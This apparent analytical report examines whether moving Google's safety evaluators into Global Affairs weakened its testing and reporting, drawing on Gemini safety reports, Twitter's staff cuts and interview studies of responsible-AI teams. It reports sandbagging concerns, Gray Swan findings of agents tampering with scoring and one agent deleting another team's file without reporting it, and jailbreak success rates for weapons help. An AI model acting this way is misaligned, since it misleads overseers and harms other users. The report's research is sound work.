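The Facebook case is more relevant to the decisions made before and after a test than to its result. Facebook delayed the ruling on the Indian politician for months, narrowed the Responsible AI team's subject to one that suited the company, and left research unpublished. In 2019 a researcher created a dummy account and followed Facebook's suggestions, which filled it with conspiracy theories within days. The public learnt of the experiment only through Haugen's documents. Google could likewise postpone an evaluation,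 choose easier scenarios or keep an awkward finding internal without altering any results.

The risk is probably greatest in the team's other work, on how chatbots affect people psychologically. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets no threshold for such harm, so managers have more freedom to decide what to study and how to respond to the findings. Those findings could also help people suing the company or legislators who want to regulate it, and Global Affairs has to deal with both. Live Action's opponents could see that Facebook had taken the label off its video, but nobody outside Google would know if managers postponed a chatbot study.

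## Published safety reports and outside ratings before and after the changes

Outsiders can at least see whether a company publishes its test results, how soon, and in how much detail. Google usually publishes a short model card with each major Gemini model. For its strongest models, it adds a longer report on the tests that its Frontier Safety Framework requires. If the evaluators' work suffers in Global Affairs, these documents might come out later or contain less.

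### Google's reports from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

The table lists the first model of each Gemini generation since early 2025, followed by the later Gemini 4 releases. It counts days from when anyone outside Google could first use the model. "Unconfirmed" means that Google may well have published a safety document, but this has not been established.

| Model | First release outside Google | First safety document | Days between | CBRN results | Outside testers | Transfer |
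|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 ("experimental") | Model card, April 16, 2025 | 22 | Yes, in the June 2025 technical report | Unnamed; first mentioned April 28 | Before |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Model card and Framework report, November 2025 | 12 at most | Yes | Unnamed | Before |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 (selected partners) | Safety & Security Report, October 2026 | 1 to 31 | Yes | Independent tests reported | After |
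| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28, 2026 (selected partners); November 10 (general) | Unconfirmed | – | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | After |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November 12, 2026 | Unconfirmed | – | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | After |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18, 2026 | Unconfirmed | – | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | After |

Google also issued cards for upgrades between these models. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) came out on August 1, 2025, the day subscribers got the model, and reported that the model had reached the early-warning threshold for CBRN risks. Google could therefore publish an awkward result promptly while the evaluators were in DeepMind. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) followed in February 2026.

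Judging by dates alone, Google's safety reporting didn't get worse with the first release after the transfer. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30, about four weeks after the evaluators were due to move. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach on October 13. If the report came out with that post, it followed the announcement by 13 days. Only selected partners had the model when it was announced.

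The Argon report is also long, at more than 90 pages. About twelve cover tests for CBRN risks, which Drecksler says King's team ran. Google's staff described how an attacker might use the model, assessed it against both the Tracked and the Critical Capability Levels, and reported independent outside tests. They also considered whether the model could recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which would make a reassuring result unreliable. This is a fairly new worry for evaluators.

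Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered CBRN risks, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, but took only an "exploratory approach" to misalignment, whereas the Argon report has a full chapter on loss of control. In it, Google finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, but that the research process as a whole has not accelerated significantly. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google had already promised more essential information than in earlier cards, so the trend towards fuller reports began before the transfer.

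The Argon report has separate passages on independent testing for CBRN risks, cybersecurity and manipulation. Such tests are more useful to readers if the testers are named, because outsiders can then ask them to confirm the company's account. A reader made this point in a comment on AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Gemini 3's safety documents, objecting that Google had not identified the institutions involved.

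Anca Dragan, who has led DeepMind's research on safety and alignment, signed the October post with Raluca Ada Popa. King signed Google's broader annual report in February. This may mean that DeepMind still leads on safety reports for individual models. If so, those reports will be a limited guide to conditions in King's team. But bylines are weak evidence, and the two publications had different purposes.

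### Two restricted launches

Google limited early access to its new models. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, 2026) reported that the company would keep Argon from the public for the time being. Four weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the next flagship. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it at first, while Google gathered feedback and worked on its safeguards. Thirteen days later, Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

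These launches are evidence against the most pessimistic prediction about the transfer, that nobody would be left with the standing to slow a release. They are weaker evidence about King's team. Google restricted the models to people who defend computer systems, which suggests that hacking was the main concern, and its security staff reportedly stayed in DeepMind. Staged launches were also not new. In February, when the evaluators still worked in DeepMind, Google (2026) described phasing its launches, although it was referring to languages and regions.

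### Four versions of the rules

Google has revised the Framework while reporting under it. Google DeepMind lists version 1.0 (May 17, 2024), version 2.0 (February 4, 2025), version 3.0 (September 22, 2025) and version 3.1 (April 17, 2026). Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation to the dangers that Google tests for, so the Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro reports covered different sets of dangers. A company can also reduce the number of alarms by raising a threshold, without changing its tests or models.

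All four versions came out while the evaluators were still in DeepMind. They were published about seven to nine months apart, so the first one since the transfer would be due around the end of 2026. Version 3.1 includes a record of past changes. If the next version has one too, readers will be able to check whether any CBRN threshold has changed and what reason Google gives.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

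Google's worst documented delay in publishing a safety report began in March 2025, well before the transfer, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one while calling the model its most capable yet. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to development of the most powerful AI, Gemini's head of product, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch on April 3 that there was no model card because Google considered the release "experimental". Doshi had previously worked in the Responsible AI organisation.

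Critics told Fortune (2025) that Google had broken commitments it made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. AI companies had also promised at the summit to explain what part outsiders played in assessing their models. Fortune asked Google whether the British government's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google didn't answer and said only that it had run its own tests before the release.

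Google published the model card on April 16, together with a "preview" version that PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testing until April 28, when Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without identifying them.

The card's brevity also drew criticism from Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, who called the card "meager". Google told Fortune that it would publish a more complete report "once per model family". Bankston pointed out that this might leave specialised versions, such as one trained further for cybersecurity, without published tests, even though such training can change a model's behaviour markedly. The May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) confirmed that the technical report would come only after the series was generally available. That report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came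 out in June, about twelve weeks after the public first used the model.

In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that outside testers, including the AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

Much of this disagreement is about when a model counts as released. Google published its card 22 days after the experimental launch, but two months before general availability in mid-June. The critics have the stronger argument, at least where a trial is open to the public. Google could reasonably say that an early trial helps it find problems before a full launch, but the "experimental" label did not limit who could use the model, and it would not reduce the harm if the model helped somebody with a weapon.

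King's evaluators were not yet in Global Affairs, so being close to Gemini's developers and separate from the lobbyists did not ensure timely reporting. The evaluators may have finished their tests before the launch, and somebody else may have delayed the model card. The delay would then be a failure of publication, and a division that answers to governments might well do better at that. Global Affairs has to explain broken promises to members of parliament, which gives it a reason to publish on time. It may have less reason to include an embarrassing result, so the contents of the reports deserve more attention than their dates.

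### OpenAI's testing times and missing cards

OpenAI had similar trouble after it dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, and one said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

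Automation could explain much of the time saved. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. The work of a biologist who spends weeks trying to get useful help from a model, learning from each failure, is harder to shorten. The GPT-4 tester's account suggests that some discoveries depend on this slower work. OpenAI's answer would have been more convincing with figures on which tests it had automated and which it had shortened.

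That same month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card (its term for a model card), saying the model was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported. In February it had launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing the agent's card, almost exactly the same delay as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each company decided for itself how to apply the term it relied on, which was "experimental" for Google and "frontier" for OpenAI.

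OpenAI's reorganisations don't explain its limited safety reporting very well. Superalignment was not responsible for testing each release, and the Preparedness team, which did test for catastrophic risks, still existed in 2025. Safety experts also criticised Meta's card for Llama 4, released that April, which was short as well. Within about a month, three companies with different arrangements for their safety staff had all published less than critics expected. Google had its evaluators in the laboratory, OpenAI had lost two specialist teams, and Meta had moved most of its Responsible AI staff into product work. A race to release models could explain all three cases.

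### What the AI Safety Index rewards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence on each company, and outside experts use it to assign letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Google DeepMind received a C− in July 2025 and a C that December, narrowly behind Anthropic and OpenAI both times. Both grades predate the transfer and can serve as a baseline for later ones.

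The evidence on dangerous abilities comes largely from the companies' own documents. For the July edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers. It rated Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro's CBRN tests as moderately detailed, with numerical results, comparisons with other AI models and a verdict under the Framework. It rated Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations, including a trial of how much the model helped people trying to acquire a biological weapon. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had published no such evaluations. The institute's November sheet also noted details such as the software that testers gave the models and the baselines they used.

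This comparison is useful to anyone who has to rely on published evidence, but the scores depend on disclosure as well as good testing. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes little will score badly, and its score may improve without any extra tests if it moves its evaluators into a division skilled at writing reports and answering questionnaires. If Google's grade rises in the first edition to cover the period after the transfer, somebody should check whether the increase came from risk assessment or information sharing.

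### Gray Swan's tests of Gemini 4

Gray Swan, a security startup, avoids this problem by testing the models itself. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, combines 17 sets of tests, and Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The tracker lists November 18 for Neon and November 12 for Hydrogen, which are probably release dates, since its date for Carbon matches the general release.

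One set of ratings measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. Small lapses like this may point to larger problems where more is at stake, a concern also raised in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026).

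Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the previous generation. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. The gap between Neon and Astra is therefore equivalent to just under two scenarios, and the gap between Neon and 3.8 Flash to almost fourteen, which is far too many to be a chance result of which tasks were chosen.

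That looks like a large improvement after the transfer, but the transfer is unlikely to have caused it. Flash models are Google's fast, cheap line, so 3.8 Flash is a poor comparison for earlier flagships. Hydrogen and Neon came out six days apart, under the same organisational structure, and one cheated more than twice as often as the other. Cheating also depends heavily on how developers train a model and what they reward. King's team could at most have pointed out the problem, and there is no public evidence that the team worked on it.

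Two other sets of tests are closer to the team's own work. They measure how often attempts to get around a model's safeguards produce help with chemical or biological weapons. Attempts on Google's Neon succeeded 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's Astra. On this evidence, Google's safeguards were weaker than OpenAI's, but the comparison can't show whether they were stronger or weaker than before the evaluators moved. The tests also don't measure how much harm a model could do if somebody got past its safeguards, which is what King's team mainly tried to find out.

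### Too short a record

The record since September is too short to show what effect the transfer had. Argon reached its first outside users within weeks of the planned move, so its developers must have built and tested most of it while the evaluators were still in DeepMind. Carbon followed only eight weeks after the move. A team that loses touch with developers would probably feel the effects gradually, as colleagues change jobs and informal contacts lapse, and its published reports might look normal for several releases.

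Competition could produce the same symptoms. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) describes a long gap at the top of Google's range before Argon. Google then released four models in seven weeks. According to Franzen, Carbon ranked first on one independent index of AI ability with 59 points, one more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Any company with so small a lead is under pressure to rush its tests, whoever employs the testers. New laws that require developers to publish safety information could have the opposite effect, keeping the reports on time even if the evaluators lost influence.

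The safety reports for Carbon, Hydrogen, Neon and the next flagship are the most useful documents to watch, because Google will have done a growing share of the testing under the new arrangement. A reader could compare their CBRN sections with the twelve pages on Argon to check for missing tests or results copied from an earlier model. Google tested Argon for cheating too, so its figures for later models can be compared with Gray Swan's. The next version of the Framework will show whether the thresholds have changed, and Google's annual responsibility report, whose 2026 edition came out in February, may show who now represents the evaluators.

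None of these documents is likely to cover the chatbot studies, which fall outside the Framework. The best public evidence of that work would be research papers by the team's members, but a lack of papers would mean little until it had lasted a year or more.

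## Measurements of Twitter after its safety staff were cut

Elon Musk bought Twitter on October 27, 2022, dismissed about half its staff the following week and later renamed it X. Regulators and researchers could measure, among other things, the number of hateful posts on Twitter and how long the company took to deal with complaints about them. When Meta broke up its safety teams, outsiders had little beyond the company's own statements about how the work continued.

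### What Twitter cut

The machine-learning ethics team led by Rumman Chowdhury, which audited Twitter's algorithms for bias and unintended harm, was among the first to be cut. Twitter had formed the team in 2021 and recruited researchers who openly criticised the industry. They found evidence of racial bias in the software that cropped users' pictures, and Twitter stopped using it. Gizmodo (2022) found about half a dozen members announcing their dismissals, one of whom wrote that only one person was left. Twitter also eliminated its entire human rights team, which had investigated abuse of journalists, activists and dissidents.

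Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, wrote that the layoffs of November 4 had affected 15% of his department, compared with about 50% of the company, and that front-line moderators were affected least, according to Fortune (2022). Twitter then cut roughly 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors, according to a Platformer report cited by Fortune (2022). Roth resigned in November, and by the end of the month he said that the company no longer had enough staff for safety work (Reuters' *Twitter not safer under Elon Musk* (2022)).

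In January 2023 Twitter also cut workers who handled misinformation policy, appeals and state media. Ella Irwin, the new head of trust and safety, said that "thousands of people" still moderated content and that the company had not cut the teams that did this work daily, according to The Express Tribune's *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation*.

X itself gave more exact figures to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which had questioned the company about hate on its service and published the answers in January 2024. According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, the number of trust and safety staff worldwide fell by 30% between the purchase and May 2023. The number of safety engineers fell by 80%, from 279 to 55, and the number of directly employed moderators by 52%, from 107 to 51. The number of contract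 moderators fell by 12%, from 2,613 to 2,305.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the loss of 4,400 contractors, but most of them probably weren't moderators. Contractors did many jobs at Twitter, and Roth had put the number of front-line moderators at just over 2,000. X may also have hired replacements before May. Either way, X seems to have kept most of its moderators but lost most of the engineers who built their tools.

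### Slower answers to complaints

X also told eSafety that it was taking 20% longer to respond to user reports of hateful posts than before the purchase, and 75% longer to respond to reports of hateful direct messages.

Of all the measurements, these come closest to showing a direct effect of the cuts. Fewer people with weaker tools take longer to handle reports, and X had no reason to exaggerate the delay. But the delay also depends on how many reports come in. If users were posting and reporting more hate, even the old staff would have taken longer to respond, and the percentages alone don't separate the two effects.

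Review speed also doesn't measure whether moderators make the right decisions, and a company can speed up reviews by looking at each report less carefully. In May 2026 X promised the British regulator Ofcom that it would review British users' reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours (Ofcom (2026)). X met its targets in the first quarterly report. Ofcom was still concerned about how well X removed such material, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

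*X's Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, tested X's moderation in October 2026 and found that the company enforced its own rules inconsistently. This result reveals little about the effects of the 2022 cuts, because X has had almost four years to make other changes.

### Counting hateful posts

In *X under Musk's leadership* (2025), Hickey, Fessler and colleagues counted hateful posts in English from January 1, 2022, to June 9, 2023, about ten months before the purchase and seven after it. They collected posts from five randomly chosen five-minute periods each day that contained at least one word from a list of slurs and similar terms. Many such posts are harmless, for instance when somebody objects to a slur or members of a group use it for themselves. The researchers therefore scored the posts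 with Perspective, Google's software for detecting abusive language, and discarded any that scored below 0.7 for toxicity or above 0.3 for sexually explicit content. They read 100 unfiltered posts and found 44 clearly harmful, compared with 91 of 100 posts that passed the filter.

The estimated average number of hateful posts per week rose from 2,179 before the purchase to 3,246 after it, an increase of about 50%. Ordinary posts, which the researchers sampled by searching for "thing", "any" and "tell", rose by 8%. Posts with transphobic slurs increased by 260%, those with racist slurs by 42% and those with homophobic slurs by about 30%.

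The sample contained about 3,000 hateful posts, or some 40 a week. That is enough to compare long periods, but a single week can be misleading. The largest spike came in April 2023, when a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman set off a boycott. Excluding that week, the overall increase was 44%.

In an earlier paper, some of the same researchers found that hate speech roughly doubled right after the purchase. The newer paper left out a common insult about intelligence that often targeted no particular group, and it compared Musk's tenure with a longer period before the purchase. An expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain considered the longer period a strength. Both papers covered only posts in English, which make up about 31% of posts on X.

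Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". To test this, Hickey and colleagues looked for groups of accounts that posted the same hashtags in the same order, shared the same posts or were active at the same times. These accounts were about as active after the purchase as before. A random sample of 100 accounts looked more like bots than an earlier sample, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave more weight to more active accounts. They therefore found no sign of the promised reduction and only weak evidence of an increase. Their methods make some mistakes, and one flagged the official account of the National Basketball Association.

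### Posts and views

On December 2, 2022, Musk wrote that "hate speech impressions", meaning views of hateful posts, were continuing to decline even though Twitter was gaining users. X later described its policy as "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", which meant leaving more hateful posts online but showing them to fewer people.

Hateful posts can become more common while views of them fall. If 1,000 hateful posts get 100 views each, they get 100,000 views in total. If the number of posts then rises by 50% to 1,500 but each gets only 60 views, total views fall by 10% to 90,000. Views are arguably the better measure of harm, since a post does no harm if nobody reads it. But X did not publish the evidence behind its claims. It may also have defined hateful posts differently from the researchers, since it came to treat "cisgender", a standard word for people who are not transgender, as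 a slur.

Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes instead. In their 2023 data, posts with more likes tended to have more views (a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match). Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, from 4,158 to 7,066 a week.

The paper gives the rise in likes on ordinary posts as 4% in its introduction and 24% in its results, but its weekly averages rose from 64.0 million to 84.6 million, an increase of 32%. If the averages are right, likes on hateful posts grew about 29% more than likes on ordinary ones, a much smaller gap than the 4% figure implies.

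Likes per hateful post rose from 2.4 to 2.7. If X had been hiding such posts effectively, that number should have fallen. However, people mostly like what they approve of, so an influx of users who enjoy slurs could have raised likes without raising views. The study is evidence against X's claim but does not refute it. X could settle the question by publishing its view counts and its definition of hate speech, but it did not immediately respond when The Independent asked about the study. Some of the people best placed to check the claim were on Chowdhury's team, which had studied how Twitter's algorithms amplify posts, but Musk had dismissed them.

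### Separating the causes

The increase in hate speech began just before Musk took over, when the old safety staff were still in place. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have been anticipating the looser moderation he had announced. Under Musk, the company then restored accounts it had suspended for promoting hate, and in April 2023 it removed protections for transgender people from its rules. The American midterm elections also took place within two weeks of the purchase. The study can't separate the effect of losing the safety teams from these other factors, and Hickey and colleagues don't claim that it does. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, was probably right to describe "a bit of a perfect storm" of staff cuts and restored accounts, but her description doesn't show how much each contributed.

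Transphobic posts rose about six times as much as racist ones in percentage terms. Changed rules and the politics of the time explain that difference better than a general shortage of moderators, which should let through more hate of every kind. This is only weak evidence about the cause of the increase, and the cuts may still have contributed, since all three types of slur became more common.

Twitter's moderators had also been removing little hate speech before the purchase. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from September 21, 2022. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely, but hateful tweets did not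 clearly differ from neutral ones once the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

Musk ran Twitter for most of those five months, but the researchers hold the earlier team mainly responsible because it stayed for roughly the first month and did not promptly remove even the most obviously violent tweets. Excluding accounts that Musk restored did not change their estimates.

These figures put a rough limit on how much the staff cuts could have increased hateful tweets. If Twitter had stopped removing them altogether, the number left online would have risen by a quarter, from 80 in every 100 posted to 100, which is only half the increase that Hickey and colleagues found. This calculation leaves out deterrence and the fact that suspended users cannot post again, so the true effect of moderation could be larger.

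More moderators could still have reduced users' exposure to hate. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they are getting, and people review them from the top. With the number of moderators X reported in 2023, the simulated system prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages. Preventing 80% in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. A high level of protection would require roughly 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

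### Why Google's transfer is harder to measure

Google's transfer was a much smaller change than Twitter's cuts. Google planned to move about 90 evaluators without dismissing them, and it kept the same owner and published rules. Any effect on the evaluators' work is therefore likely to be smaller and slower to appear. It would also be hard to separate from the effect of DeepMind's change of leadership that same month. Researchers could not isolate the effect of Twitter's cuts even with millions of public posts to study, and most of what Google's evaluators do is not public.

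The Twitter measurements also mostly concern moderators, who deal with posts that users have already written. Chowdhury's team was much more like Helen King's evaluators because it looked for harm in the company's own software, and none of the counts measures the effect of losing that team. For example, a biased cropping tool that nobody audits does not increase the number of hateful posts and probably adds few complaints.

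A missed weapons risk would be even harder to count. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages, so even a modest change can show up in the data. An attack carried out with an AI model's help, by contrast, might never happen. Suppose, for illustration, that poorer testing doubled the chance of such an attack from 1% to 2% a year. The chance of ten years without one would fall only from about 90% to 82%, so that would still be the likely result.

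Psychological harm from chatbots is probably common enough for researchers to count, but Google holds most of the conversations they would need. For the weapons tests, the nearest equivalent to X's response times would be figures on the evaluators' access, such as how many days they wait for a new version of a model and how many versions reach users without a new assessment. Google could compare these figures from before and after the transfer without waiting for anything to go wrong.

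## Interviews with people who do ethics and safety work inside companies

Google has not published how long its evaluators wait for access to a new model, but researchers have been asking people in similar jobs about their access and influence since 2019. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. One of the researchers, Rumman Chowdhury, later led the ethics team that Musk cut at Twitter. Eleven of the 26 interviewees volunteered for responsible-AI work on top of their official jobs, and more than half worked alone. Their companies most commonly acted only under pressure from the press or the law, and it was often unclear who was responsible for dealing with a problem.

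*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The ethics staff generally had friendly colleagues but little authority, so they had to persuade others to make changes. The paper identifies three main obstacles: the priority given to product launches, the difficulty of measuring ethics, and frequent reorganisations.

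The work has since become more regular. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. From 2023 onwards, researchers more often found dedicated jobs and routine tests. But in more than 120 of the studies, researchers reported that companies often gave this work a lower priority than developing AI.

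Researchers do not yet seem to have published an interview study of a team like Helen King's. Most interviewees in the studies covered here dealt with fairness, transparency or harmful content, not weapons risks. The nearest match is *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 people in China involved in red-teaming generative AI, only six of whom worked inside technology companies. The studies are therefore more useful for understanding how reviewers get information and influence than for judging the quality of weapons tests.

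### Depending on the product team's goodwill

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) has the most detailed evidence on access. It is based on interviews in 2023 with 26 ethics professionals at eight American companies. Sixteen of them stressed the importance of building relationships with product teams, partly to find out what those teams were planning. An applied researcher on a new team said they relied on "folk knowledge" to work out which systems they should audit and which they couldn't yet. Another interviewee's team had its own engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find products to work on.

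Staff who knew about a product could not always test it properly either. One applied scientist could not get a connection that reproduced how the product would behave for customers, and had to write programs to collect its output instead. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a similar problem at a single organisation, where researchers sat in on meetings and interviewed five employees. The researchers had set out to improve the templates and checklists for responsible-AI reviews, but found that the more pressing problem was getting project teams to engage with the reviews at all.

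This dependence suggests that a transfer would do some harm even if the team keeps its staff and budget, because people in another division have fewer chances to pick up news or ask a favour. But working near the developers did not guarantee access. Ahlawat and colleagues describe the ethics teams as already part of product or engineering organisations, yet a manager in one of these organisations said that release dates were sometimes kept secret.

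The danger is greatest where access is voluntary. Developers can't easily refuse the CBRN tests that Google's Framework requires, though they could still hand over a model late. King's staff may depend more on developers' goodwill for their chatbot studies, which the Framework doesn't cover.

### Product measures and legal ones

Companies often judged ethics work by measures designed for other purposes. Rakova and colleagues found that practitioners in product teams had to express their results as clicks, new users or lost customers. Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern, whom they call James, at a company that depended on user engagement. His team wanted to slow some activity on the platform to prevent harm. To convince the company, they had to show that it would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting, and James saw no evidence that strong while he was there.

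Moving to Global Affairs should not make this problem worse. A division that handles law and policy has less reason to judge its staff by clicks, so evaluators might even find it easier to justify work that doesn't help a product grow.

They may instead have to justify it by its legal value. A few of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees were frustrated that much of their teams' work had shifted to compliance. One, who had worked on explaining AI decisions to users before the shift, said that the team was now doing the right thing for the business and "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products". Although this is the experience of one person at an unnamed company, it is the closest testimony to what might happen at Google, because the team continued to exist but its work became narrower.

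Ren and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which an outside expert testing a Chinese government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. Chinese censorship makes this case unusual, but testers anywhere could end up looking mainly for what a regulator has already listed.

Fear of lawsuits can also discourage research. Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 people at 13 companies for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024). One said that even a weak lawsuit could embarrass a company by forcing it to disclose internal documents, and that companies were unsure whether responsible-AI work might itself create legal risk. At Google, such worries are more likely to hold back the chatbot studies than the weapons tests, which governments want.

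### The personal risk of objecting

Ali and colleagues interviewed a man they call Dave, who had started the ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to discover a problem just before a launch and have to tell everyone to stop, with no protection if they resented it. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. In Ren and colleagues' study, a tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the testers should let the defending side win to avoid trouble later.

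An unhappy reviewer may have no other team to join. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that an engineer can usually get away from a bad manager by changing teams, whereas a company often has only one responsible-AI team. Google is large enough to offer alternatives, but it refused when some of King's staff asked to join research teams at DeepMind.

The interviews give little reason to expect a transfer to increase this risk overall. Evaluators might find it easier to object to a Gemini release when it is no longer their own division's product. But publishing a result that embarrasses Google could become riskier, because Global Affairs has to deal with the embarrassment.

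### How reorganisations break working relationships

Reorganisations were common enough at the interviewees' companies to have a nickname, "reorgs". James said managers treated them as continuous improvement, like testing small changes to a website. His team had three bosses during his three-month internship, so he couldn't find out what the company had already learned, which would have helped him avoid repeating old projects.

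Ali and colleagues suggest that reorganisations could also disrupt the relationships on which ethics staff depend. Suppose an engineer tells a reviewer about new features a month before launch, although no rule requires it. If a reorganisation moves the engineer to another product, the replacement may not know that the reviewer exists. The reviewer then hears about launches late or not at all until they build a new relationship.

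There is good evidence that reviewers rely on such relationships. Rakova and colleagues also found that whether people could resolve ethical disputes often depended on their "network of high trust relationships". The evidence that reorganisations break those networks is much weaker. James described lost knowledge, but Ali and colleagues inferred the wider damage, and they do not quote anyone who missed a launch after losing a contact.

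Even so, of the four mechanisms, this one gives the clearest reason to expect harm from a transfer that leaves staff and budget unchanged. The harm would probably be slower than after a split, because Google planned to move King's whole team. Its members would still have one another, and on their first day in Global Affairs they would still know the same developers. But they would need to replace contacts who changed jobs. If an evaluator starts with ten useful contacts and a fifth of those remaining change jobs each year, about eight will be left after one year and five after three. An evaluator inside the laboratory would meet many of the newcomers through normal work, while one in Global Affairs would have to seek them out.

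Google could prevent much of this by requiring developers to notify the evaluators of every significant new version. The evaluators would have lost some contacts even if the team had stayed, because Google was reorganising other parts of DeepMind.

### Where a central office or some distance helped

Several interviewees gained influence through formal rules and powerful allies. At one company in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, ethics staff first offered an optional review and had to go "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. The review later became compulsory with support from senior managers, alongside the reviews for privacy, accessibility and security. A minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described a similar system, in which every new product started with an impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses.

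Lawyers could be especially effective allies. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, this would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Deng and colleagues conclude that appeals to regulation work especially well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. These findings support Google's claim that the move could give its evaluators more influence, at least over risks that the law covers.

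Senior sponsors also helped, but Wang and colleagues found that these sponsors usually had only some of the power they needed. Their interest could also arise by chance, as when one chief executive took up the subject after attending an academic conference.

Formal procedures did not always give reviewers real influence. An applied scientist who joined the preparations for a major launch three months before the deadline was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Ahlawat and colleagues note that this company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

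Distance from developers may help testers. One tester told Ren and colleagues that people who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. But eleven participants in the study said that testing began only after the software had been built, when serious faults were expensive to fix, and Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development. Testers could avoid both problems by seeing models early but planning their attacks independently.

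Being closer to other safety staff might also help. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 content moderation professionals, who felt overburdened and isolated from their closest peers. King's staff would at least have trust and safety colleagues in the same division.

### Who agreed to talk

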